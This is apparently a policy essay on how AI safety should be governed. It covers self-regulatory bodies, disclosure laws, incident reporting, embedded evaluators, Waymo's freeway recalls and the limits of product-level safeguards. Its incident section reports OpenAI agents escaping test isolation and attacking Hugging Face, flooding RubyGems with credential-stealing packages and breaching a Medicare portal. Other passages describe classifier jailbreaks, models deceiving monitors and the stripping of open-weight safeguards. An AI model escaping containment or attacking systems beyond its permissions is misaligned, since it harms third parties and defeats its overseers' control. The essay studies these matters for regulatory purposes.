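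The FINRA form has had the more prominent supporters. Thomas (2026) proposed it in April. In June, Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, called for an industry-backed organisation under federal oversight that would set standards and verify voluntary audits. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own design in July. Fortune (2026) reports that the leading AI companies would fund the body, but independent experts and people from the open-source community would sit on its board. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Participation would be voluntary at first but later required to release a model in the United States.

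At that later stage, the scheme would come close to the advance approval that Sacks opposes. Even so, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Republican senator Dave McCormick favoured the idea, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The administration circulated a draft executive order to create such a body, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the draft had stalled.

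Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, raised concerns about a national AI regulator in a call with Trump in mid-August. A month later, Gold (2026) reported in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in talks about forming their own standards body. Zuckerberg then signed the September pledge, which has no enforcement mechanism, and called it a start.

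Campaigners quoted in Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech* (2026) oppose any self-regulation by technology billionaires, while some conservatives object that self-regulatory bodies like FINRA already have too much power. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) notes that the Examiner had published an argument for abolishing such bodies a year earlier, as an unaccountable "administrative state inside the administrative state". The article still supports a FINRA for AI because ordinary federal rulemaking is slow. City Journal also sees self-regulation as the best prospect for sensible measures.

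The two forms differ most in how they would handle an unwilling company. Film ratings work because studios reach audiences through cinemas, which can refuse unrated films. Grok reached its users through xAI's own social network, so a poor rating would have done little unless app stores or advertisers had acted on it. Voluntary ratings also don't change the situation of the two developers in the earlier table, since either can still skip the tests. A compulsory body with real penalties would change both their situation and xAI's.

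But a body funded by the industry may be too lenient with it. The Council on Foreign Relations compares this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. To guard against this, FINRA has more public members than industry members on its board, though public members can also develop conflicts of interest. The article proposes a stricter separation for AI, in which companies could pay for shared testing equipment but should not fund whoever defines "safe".

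Government supervision brings a different risk. The Cato Institute (2026) describes a clear division of labour in which private experts test models and a federal agency makes the final decision on blocking a release, but warns that the history of securities regulation gives reason to doubt the division would stay clear. Gadinis worries about who would control that agency. Since a Supreme Court decision in June 2026, he writes, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. An AI regulator could therefore be strict with companies the president disliked and lenient with his friends.

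Gadinis would therefore have a body outside government set the standards and independent auditors check that companies meet them, as in accounting. Accountants' professional bodies founded an international standards committee in 1973 and ran it themselves until 2001, when it became a board whose full-time members had to give up their ties to accounting firms. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards. The profession restructured the committee under pressure from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which had refused to recognise the committee's rules until it did so.

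## Who has the knowledge that safety depends on

Whether companies or governments should set safety standards depends partly on who knows enough to set them well. Shavell's theory favours liability where companies know more about a risk than officials do. AI developers know things about their models that nobody else knows, but safety depends on at least five kinds of knowledge, and developers have a clear lead in only one. Opponents of AI regulation nevertheless often assume that developers know best.

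| Knowledge | Who has most of it | What they often can't see |
|---|---|---|
| How the developer trained and tested the model | The developer | Weaknesses that its own staff overlooked |
| How people use the product | The product maker | Flaws that came with the model |
| What attackers can do | Security researchers, governments and the attackers | How the developer's safeguards work inside |
| What harms patients or children | Doctors, teachers and crisis counsellors | What the model does across millions of conversations |
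| Which failures recur across companies | Evaluators who work with several developers | Whatever each developer withholds |

A developer has the training data, the earlier versions of the model and the results of its own tests, but it can still miss what an outsider would find. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents. Rein found several new vulnerabilities, even though Anthropic had built the systems and knew far more about them.

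Companies further down the supply chain have most of the knowledge of how people use a product. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* gives the example of a software company that adapts a general-purpose model to summarise doctors' notes. The model's developer can't anticipate every clinical use, and the software company can't easily identify the vulnerabilities its product inherited from the model. Each would need the other's knowledge to judge whether the summaries are safe.

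Both companies may also lack medical knowledge. A summary that leaves out a drug allergy can look fine to an engineer, while a nurse would see the danger at once. Companies can bring in this knowledge, as Anthropic did when it took ThroughLine's advice on conversations about self-harm, so the lack of it is a weak argument for regulation by itself. The argument is stronger if a company doesn't realise it needs advice, or ignores advice that would lose it customers.

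Some knowledge about attackers is secret. An intelligence agency may know which groups want to build a weapon and which step they can't manage. It can't publish this without helping them or exposing its sources, so a developer may spend its effort guarding a step that every serious attacker has already solved. Companies keep secrets about attacks too. Anthropic gave selected organisations its Mythos model to find flaws in their software, under agreements that restricted what they could pass on. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reports that a change to those terms let JPMorganChase formally share such flaws with smaller banks for the first time. Smaller banks can depend on the same software, so their systems might have contained flaws that JPMorganChase had found but couldn't tell them about.

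A developer can't tell from its own records whether a failure is unique to its model or common across the industry. In a pilot in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models write before they answer. This let METR compare four companies that wouldn't normally show each other their unreleased models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk that AI agents inside these companies act against their developers' intentions. But the pilot covered only one month, and participation was voluntary.

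### What a regulator must know before it can ask

The developer has more of the first kind of knowledge than outsiders do. This information asymmetry worsens what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Some of that data may already exist inside a company, and policymakers won't get it by waiting unless someone makes the company share it.

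The gap between what developers and outsiders know is widest for models that a company uses only internally. Anyone can try a public chatbot, and users, researchers and journalists soon report what it does. Internal models don't get this public scrutiny, and they may also be more dangerous. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that developers often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. Internal models may also be able to access the company's code and start training runs.

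Kwon and Casper find a circular problem in the law. A regulator normally establishes that an activity falls within its powers, then demands information, judges whether the company has complied, and enforces the rules if it hasn't. For an internal model, the first step depends on facts that only the company knows, such as how much computing power went into training, what the model can do and what the company uses it for. The regulator can't demand these facts until it has shown that its powers apply.

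The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights, but officials would first have to know which companies to ask. The bill's ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only when a model left the developer's custody. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for years in breach of the law, and officials might never find out unless an employee told them.

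This problem is less serious for famous companies, because officials can suspect from public information alone that a company like OpenAI trains advanced models. It is more serious when an investment firm quietly trains a large model for its own trading, or when officials need to find out which unreleased models a well-known developer is using. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, addresses the first case by requiring large developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. But the register doesn't list developers' internal models or describe what those models can do.

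Regulators in other industries get information earlier. Kwon and Casper point out that US nuclear plants have resident inspectors who can see monitoring data as it arrives, and that drug companies submit detailed trial plans to the FDA before testing begins. Both regulators can also more easily find the activity they oversee, because a reactor is hard to hide and a drug trial needs patients.

### What disclosure laws collect

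Disclosure laws are meant to narrow the gap by requiring developers to report without being asked. The main ones are California's SB 53, the RAISE Act, and the EU's AI Act with its code of practice for general-purpose models. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers can demonstrate compliance with the Act by following it. The table draws mainly on the comparison by Kwon and Casper.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
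|---|---|---|---|
| What regulators learn about internal models | Confidential quarterly summaries of risk assessments | Confidential quarterly summaries of risk assessments | A high-level description of the developer's safety process; detailed reports only when a model goes on the market |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" |
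| Who decides whether a change to a model matters | The developer | The developer | The developer |

Requiring only summaries considerably limits the two state laws. A developer might report that its internal model is unlikely to evade human oversight without giving the state the test data or any way to check the claim. In California, the developer also decides how much there is to summarise. Recommendations for amending SB 53, which appear alongside LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, note that a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing its internal risks less thoroughly. A company could therefore look worse on paper because it assessed its risks more carefully.

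The item in the last row of the table creates a timing problem. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that a company assesses in January, then retrains every day in February while giving it new tools. By March its abilities may have changed substantially, even though the company considered each change too small to disclose. Both state laws also require a review before a developer uses a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word.

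Charnock and colleagues propose asking developers more specific questions, including what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, how long internal models work without human direction, and whether anyone has tried to make a model deceive its monitors. They also suggest reporting scores on selected tests at every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Developers would find it harder to answer such questions with a general assurance, though somebody would still have to check the answers.

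Publishing all of this would be risky. Details of how a developer monitors its models could help attackers, or a misaligned model, avoid detection. News that a company had moved much of its computing power to internal research could push competitors to hurry. Charnock and colleagues would therefore publish short summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted evaluators. That division seems sensible, but it relies heavily on the people who see the full version.

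Employees are another source of information. SB 53 protects employees who report concerns if their work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. The RAISE Act has no equivalent provisions. Whistleblowers can reveal what a summary left out, but only if they recognise that something is wrong and are willing to risk their careers to report it.

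### Government testing and the June 2026 restriction

Government testers can use their knowledge of attackers to check a developer's claims independently. Anthropic and OpenAI have given Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) access to non-public versions of their classifiers. According to Charnock and colleagues, the testers found several ways around the classifiers, including universal jailbreaks, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. The developers learned from the officials despite having more information about the classifiers. This is good evidence that officials can understand the technology, at least when a government hires specialists and a company gives them access.

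CAISI has little money for such work. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* puts its operational budget at $15 million, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says the agency needs $84 million a year to carry out President Trump's AI action plan. The institute wants CAISI to do more and may overestimate the need, but even half its estimate would be nearly three times the agency's budget. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute told Axios that less than 1% of people with AI doctorates go into government, which would remain a problem even if Congress provided the money.

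A government can end up restricting a company's models when both have the same finding but no agreed way to judge it. In June 2026, the government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Axios reports that Anthropic and the government had no common view of how severe a jailbreak had to be to cause alarm.

Counting jailbreaks wouldn't have helped, because a count ignores how much harm each one allows. One technique might get a model to point out a programming error that free software would also find, while another might let a beginner shut down a hospital's network. A useful scale would have to measure what an attacker gains beyond the tools already available, how much skill the technique takes, and how quickly the developer can block it. Anthropic relied on the first measure when it compared the Amazon technique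 with what weaker models could do. Officials had not agreed to use that test, and they may have had intelligence about foreign attackers that Anthropic lacked.

An anonymous person familiar with the dispute told Axios that a shared framework might have avoided the restriction. This is one person's opinion about a hypothetical, but the form of the restriction gives it some support. A ban based on nationality doesn't repair a safeguard, and an American could have used the same technique. If officials had had a measure of severity they trusted, they would have had more reason to demand a specific repair and less reason to cut off whole groups of users.

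President Biden's executive order on AI required companies to share safety test results with the government, including whether people could trick a model into bypassing its safeguards. Trump scrapped that requirement, which might have given both sides some practice with such findings. They could still have disagreed about what the results meant, but officials who had seen jailbreak reports for several models could have compared the Amazon finding with them.

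OpenAI negotiated with the government before the wide release of GPT-5.6 in July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "very productive", while Representative Josh Gottheimer complained of "far too much confusion". The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. An executive order from June called for a voluntary framework by August 1, so during both disputes the two sides were still working out what the government needed to know.

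### Incident reports after the break-ins

Governments also learn from failures, if someone reports them. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents got around the controls that isolated them during a cybersecurity test, and about 700 of them then took part in the attack on Hugging Face. LawAI describes two earlier incidents that became known later. In May, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and some of their packages tried to steal users' credentials. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

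| Incident in 2026 | Who learned of it from OpenAI |
|---|---|
| RubyGems, May | OpenAI did not report it to the EU's AI Office |
| Medicare portal, June | The Australian government learned in September; OpenAI hasn't said whether it told the AI Office |
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI told the public and the AI Office |

Information Age reported the September date in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay of about three months could mean that OpenAI knew and said nothing, or that it took a long time to notice what its agent had done. A reporting deadline would address deliberate silence, but only a duty to look for incidents would address slow detection.

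The EU's duty to report probably applied to the Hugging Face attack, although the argument is not simple. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which it defines as those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI finds that only harm to property could plausibly fit, and that "property" here seems to mean physical objects. On a literal reading, OpenAI would have had nothing to report.

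The European Commission reads the duty more broadly. Its guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches, as does the code of practice. Neither document binds the courts, but the Commission enforces these rules and OpenAI had signed the code. The broader reading also suits the purpose of the duty, since an AI regulator told only about physical damage would miss most cyberattacks.

A second difficulty is that the Act mainly covers models on the EU market. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal one that OpenAI didn't intend to release. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on July 9, while the incident was under way. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the incident under the Act, and that OpenAI then had to report on the internal model too. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI might not have had to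 tell the AI Office anything.

The Medicare breach is harder to classify without knowing which model was involved. It caused no obvious physical damage, so it would probably have to qualify as a serious cybersecurity breach. Even a prompt report to the AI Office might not have reached Australia, whose citizens' health data was at risk.

California's law, SB 53, would have revealed less. It has four categories of critical safety incident. According to LawAI, stolen model weights and loss of control count only if someone is killed or injured, and a third category covers only disasters with 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which a developer could dispute at length. The law also applies only to models trained with more than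 10^26 calculations, and no one has publicly confirmed that the main model in the Hugging Face attack exceeded that threshold.

A California executive order has since directed state agencies to recommend a definition that covers incidents like this one. LawAI wants developers to report events that anyone could recognise, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack by itself, whether or not harm follows. Its proposal would also require them to report near misses and maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Under the proposal, the state could demand records, question witnesses and send confidential alerts to other developers with the same weakness. The state can't currently share incident reports with those developers, so only one company and a few officials may know about a failure that recurs across the industry.

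More reports would mean more trivial ones, and the state would need staff who could pick out the serious ones. Companies might also fear that a report will become evidence against them. Under the EU code, reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests going further and protecting companies from sanctions if they report, as aviation does. This could produce more candid reports, but complete protection would be hard to justify to Hugging Face, which suffered the attack and may want compensation.

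On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, so what OpenAI knew is likely to be central to the case. The RubyGems and Medicare incidents came before the attack, which could help the state if OpenAI had noticed them by July. The lawsuit may also reveal information that no disclosure law required, because a party to a civil case can usually demand internal documents and question employees under oath. But that information would come out months or years after other developers could have used it as a warning.

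### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that outside testers need to be present much earlier in a model's development. Until recently, they often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such a test couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is correct.

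The older arrangements restricted what evaluators could publish as well as what they could see. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post.

Anthropic announced a different arrangement on October 15. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore lets outsiders examine the information and publish their reasoned conclusions. Six METR staff have Anthropic laptops, desks and access to internal tools. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

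| | METR at Anthropic | The four evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Some internal resources, depending on what each assessment needs |
| Publication | METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic has no veto | The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information; in Apollo's case this can include evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
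| What evaluators may reveal about redactions | Whether they think a redaction was justified | In Apollo's case, how redactions affect its conclusions |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo can publish what it learns only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

Anthropic's terms come from *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report that quotes the company. The terms for Apollo come from its own statement, reproduced in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

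The four agreements with OpenAI differ considerably. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them and whether OpenAI would notice. METR can set its own priorities as it looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement that Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work.

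The main difference between broad and narrow access is who decides where to look. An evaluator with broad access can follow an unexpected clue into another team's records, whereas one with access to a single training run may have to ask OpenAI to widen the scope. Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees but welcomes the pilot because OpenAI chose to run it. A narrow scope also has one advantage, since six people with a definite question may learn more in four months than six people with access to the whole company.

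Even when an outside evaluator has broad access, the public may not see the evidence. On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR reports that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, a broader right than the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details could help other developers go faster. That may be a genuine safety concern, but a company protecting its commercial lead would give the same reason.

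METR's access still revealed that Anthropic's public report was less informative than the private version. In August, the public report described AI as speeding up Anthropic's research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but few readers would have guessed that the estimate was so close to two. A company required by law to publish only a summary could easily have written the same sentence.

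METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain how to interpret it as a whole, even though the company had nearly all the data.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR itself discloses the social ties. Its financial position is stronger, since Anthropic doesn't pay it for this work and it accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to IT之家's Chinese report *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR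 Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The point about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. If METR finds a serious danger, it can publish a warning, but Anthropic can ignore the warning or end the arrangement. A law could give evaluators a right to stay and require them to send the unredacted evidence to a regulator in confidence. Anthropic's reason for the November redactions was that the details might help competitors, which would be a much weaker reason to withhold them from a regulator who had to keep them secret.

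## The limits of safeguards tailored to each product

An evaluator who works inside a developer can examine the underlying model, but customers turn that model into thousands of products, each with its own users and dangers. One response is to use tailored safeguards, each designed for a single product's users, task and hazards, such as the tutoring firm's school login or its filter for bullying. If a safeguard fits well, the product maker can be strict where its users face danger and lenient everywhere else. Tailoring works best for a product with only one task, such as a self-driving car.

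### Waymo's single task

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas. The cars have to carry passengers by road without hitting anything, and a century of accident records covers most of what can go wrong. Human drivers are also an obvious standard for comparison.

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. The comparison includes crashes regardless of fault. The counts for Waymo's cars come from crash reports that federal rules require, and the human rate comes from police records in the same areas. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police.

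Waymo made this comparison itself and benefits from a good result, so its choices deserve some suspicion. But the correction for unreported crashes makes only a modest difference. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, similarly reports 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. But that study relied on mileage figures that Waymo supplied voluntarily. Other robotaxi companies don't supply theirs, so researchers can't calculate crash rates for them.

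The human benchmark in Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where the company's cars repeatedly drove into roadworks in 2026. This is the comparison's main gap for judging what happened that year.

### Roadworks on the freeway

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Waymo cars drive past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times; Waymo restricts freeway driving |
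| May 18 | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area; Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| June 16 to 29 | Waymo updates the software on all affected cars, and begins to resume freeway driving on June 25 |
| October 1 to November 9 | Eleven more incidents occur in closed freeway lanes |
| November 11 | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
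| November 19 | Waymo files another freeway recall, with the remedy unfinished |

Waymo described the spring events in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The autumn count comes from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo says the autumn incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

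The recall report gives two causes. Sometimes the software didn't recognise a construction zone, and sometimes put avoiding other freeway hazards ahead of staying out of the closed lanes. A list of hazards alone wouldn't have prevented the second problem, because the software also had to rank the hazards correctly when they conflicted. The June update improved recognition, changed the ranking and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

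Waymo knew about the hazard, wrote its own software and owned every affected car, but its cars still drove into closed lanes in the autumn. The update may have made such incidents rarer, but the counts alone aren't enough to tell, because the number of freeway miles may have changed too.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from state freeways after three of its cars entered a closure on US Route 101 on November 5 and another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic the next day. The department called Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard" to public safety, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that the department had concluded that the danger persisted despite earlier corrective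 actions and restrictions.

The department mainly took over the decision about when the cars could return. It didn't tell Waymo how to write its software. In June, Waymo's own committees chose the remedy, and the company restarted freeway driving nine days after the update began. Now Waymo has to satisfy the department that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The department has given no timetable.

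The ban was narrow, since Waymo could continue operating on surface streets, where the evidence for its safety is strongest. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in its markets outside California, where the department has no authority. The company attributed this to its own safety principles, but the timing suggests that the ban influenced the decision.

A ban can make travel less safe if passengers switch to human drivers who crash more often. Waymo's figures can't show whether human drivers crash more often on freeways. The department was mainly concerned about construction workers, who hadn't chosen to share the road with a driverless car. It also intervened late, almost six months after seven cars drove into closed lanes in one day.

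Public authorities can also supply information that a company lacks. Sierra Daily News reports that new California rules let local emergency officials declare temporary zones that driverless cars must leave or stay out of. A fire chief may know that a street is about to become dangerous before a car's sensors can detect the danger.

### Hazards nobody can list

General-purpose models are much harder to test than cars. Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, contrast two types of AI. Developers build a predictive system for a particular task, such as estimating whether a borrower will repay a loan. A generative model learns general patterns in text or images, and can then do many tasks that nobody specifically trained it to do. Waymo's driving system isn't one of their examples, but it resembles a predictive system in that its makers defined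 its task beforehand.

An evaluator can test a loan system by withholding some past loans from training, having it predict their outcomes, and comparing its predictions with what the borrowers did. The test has a clear target and a limited range of inputs, and another evaluator can repeat it. Predictive systems also tend to share hazards. Their use in hiring, lending and renting raises concerns about fairness, transparency and accountability in each case, so a regulator can write some rules that apply to all of them.

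The hazards of generative models vary much more. A model that writes children's stories might include unsuitable material. One that drafts legal documents might invent facts or expose a client's secrets, and one that writes code might introduce security flaws. Evaluators can test general abilities such as reasoning, but Wang and Barocas warn that the results are often only weakly connected to performance on real tasks. The same model can also behave very differently after further training or with a different prompt.

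A deployer can't entirely avoid this problem by building a narrow product. The tutoring firm might list wrong answers, doing pupils' homework for them and bullying as the hazards of its maths tutor, and test for all three. But the underlying model can still discuss almost anything. A pupil might ask which cleaning products she can mix, how to lose ten kilos in two weeks, or whether anyone would miss her if she were gone. The firm could instruct the model to refuse everything except maths. Refusing would be sensible for the question about cleaning products, but it would be a terrible response to the last question, because the pupil may be considering suicide.

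### 240,000 tests a year

Suppose deployers have built 5,000 products on general-purpose models, and each product has 12 hazards that its deployer tests for every quarter. That makes 240,000 tests a year. If a test takes half a working day, the testing would occupy about 545 people full time. These numbers are illustrative, and AI could run many of the tests at much lower cost. But someone who understands the product would still have to decide what counts as a good answer.

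Each product would need 48 tests a year, which would take 24 working days. A bank could easily afford this. Even a tutoring firm with six employees could probably find the time, but it might not have the skills, since different hazards could require a security specialist, a chemist or a child psychologist. The firm also can't inspect the inner workings of a model it rents.

Waymo has far more resources than a small deployer. It has a Field Safety Committee and a Safety Board, and in June it updated 3,871 cars in two weeks. If even Waymo struggled with a known hazard, thousands of small deployers are unlikely to manage a dozen hazards each.

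### Harm spread across several products

A product maker usually sees only what happens in its own product. A fraudster could use a chatbot to write a friendly script, a voice-cloning service to imitate a grandson, and a search assistant to find the grandmother's phone number. Each company might see an ordinary request, even though the requests together enable a fraud.

Some harm also accumulates without anyone intending it. A teenager who spends two hours with each of three companion chatbots could talk to AI for six hours without getting any of the break reminders that California requires every three hours, even if every company obeyed the law.

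A developer whose model runs all three chatbots might notice the pattern. But to know that the three accounts belonged to the same teenager, it would need the product makers to share data that identified her. I doubt many parents would accept that in exchange for a break reminder. They might accept it as a way to detect credible threats of violence, but the companies would have to collect the data before they knew which users were dangerous.

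### Moving to a less guarded product

If one product refuses a person's request, they can try another. Suppose 100 products each stop a particular misuse 99% of the time, and their failures are independent. The chance that all 100 stop it is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so there is about a 63% chance that at least one lets it through.

Real products don't fail independently, because many run on the same few models. The next table assumes that products on the same model rely entirely on that model's safeguard, so either all of them fail or none do.

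| Arrangement | Chance that at least one product fails | Products that typically fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 100 products with independent safeguards | 63% | One or two |
| Ten models with ten products each | About 10% | Ten |
| One model behind all 100 products | 1% | All 100 |

Every row has the same average failure rate of one product in 100. When products share a model, failures happen less often but affect more products at once. This is a large improvement for misuse such as making a biological weapon, where a single success could be catastrophic. It helps less with everyday harms, whose total depends on how many products fail, and a flaw that affects every product at once may be harder to contain. A shared safeguard also attracts more attackers, so it might not stay 99% reliable for long.

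In one respect, 63% is too high an estimate of the danger, because a would-be attacker has to find the weak product and may give up or get caught first. But if even one product that can do the job has no safeguard, the chance rises to 100%, however well the other 99 are guarded.

Users with no bad intentions switch products too. If a chatbot with strong safeguards keeps interrupting a teenager with reminders, she may switch to one that doesn't and end up with less protection.

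### Updates that undo a tested setting

In 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars were passing stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* covers software released on or after August 20, 2025 and before November 5, so an update seems to have introduced the fault. In the first known incident, on September 22, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus, then drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm.

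In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether Waymo's software update had failed to fix the problem. Most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

Waymo controls its own updates, but a deployer that rents a model often doesn't. The tutoring firm might test its system prompt in September and find that it stops the tutor from doing pupils' homework. If the developer replaces the model in November, that test will no longer be good evidence of how the tutor behaves, even though the prompt is the same.

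After Anthropic narrowed Claude Fable 5's biology filters, a biology tutor built on the model could have answered a question in August that it had refused in June, even if the firm that sold the tutor had changed nothing.

A deployer can sometimes postpone the problem by staying on an older version of the model, but it may miss security fixes. Testing again after every update is safer but more expensive. If the models behind the 5,000 products changed every month, the number of annual tests would rise from 240,000 to 720,000.

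### Removing the safeguards from open-weight models

Users of an open-weight model can undo its safeguards on purpose. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin describe a 2023 experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Participants asked a model from Meta how to obtain live 1918 influenza virus in order to release it, and the model refused. The researchers then removed the safeguards with further training that cost roughly $200, compared with the estimated $5 million Meta had spent training the original. The altered model gave step-by-step advice.

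Arbel and colleagues note that the recipe isn't the hardest part of making and using a biological weapon. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how easily the safeguards could be removed than of how dangerous the model was.

The $200 figure is now dated, and retraining a much larger model could cost more. But in 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* still described the safeguards of open-weight models as easier to remove, and noted that developers can't recall these models after release. Wang and Barocas explain that people can retrain a generative model without knowing how its developer built it, so the developer can't prevent retraining by keeping its methods secret.

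Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data should be harder to undo than refusal training, because the model has less to reveal once it stops refusing. But someone who has the missing documents can train the model on them or include them in a prompt.

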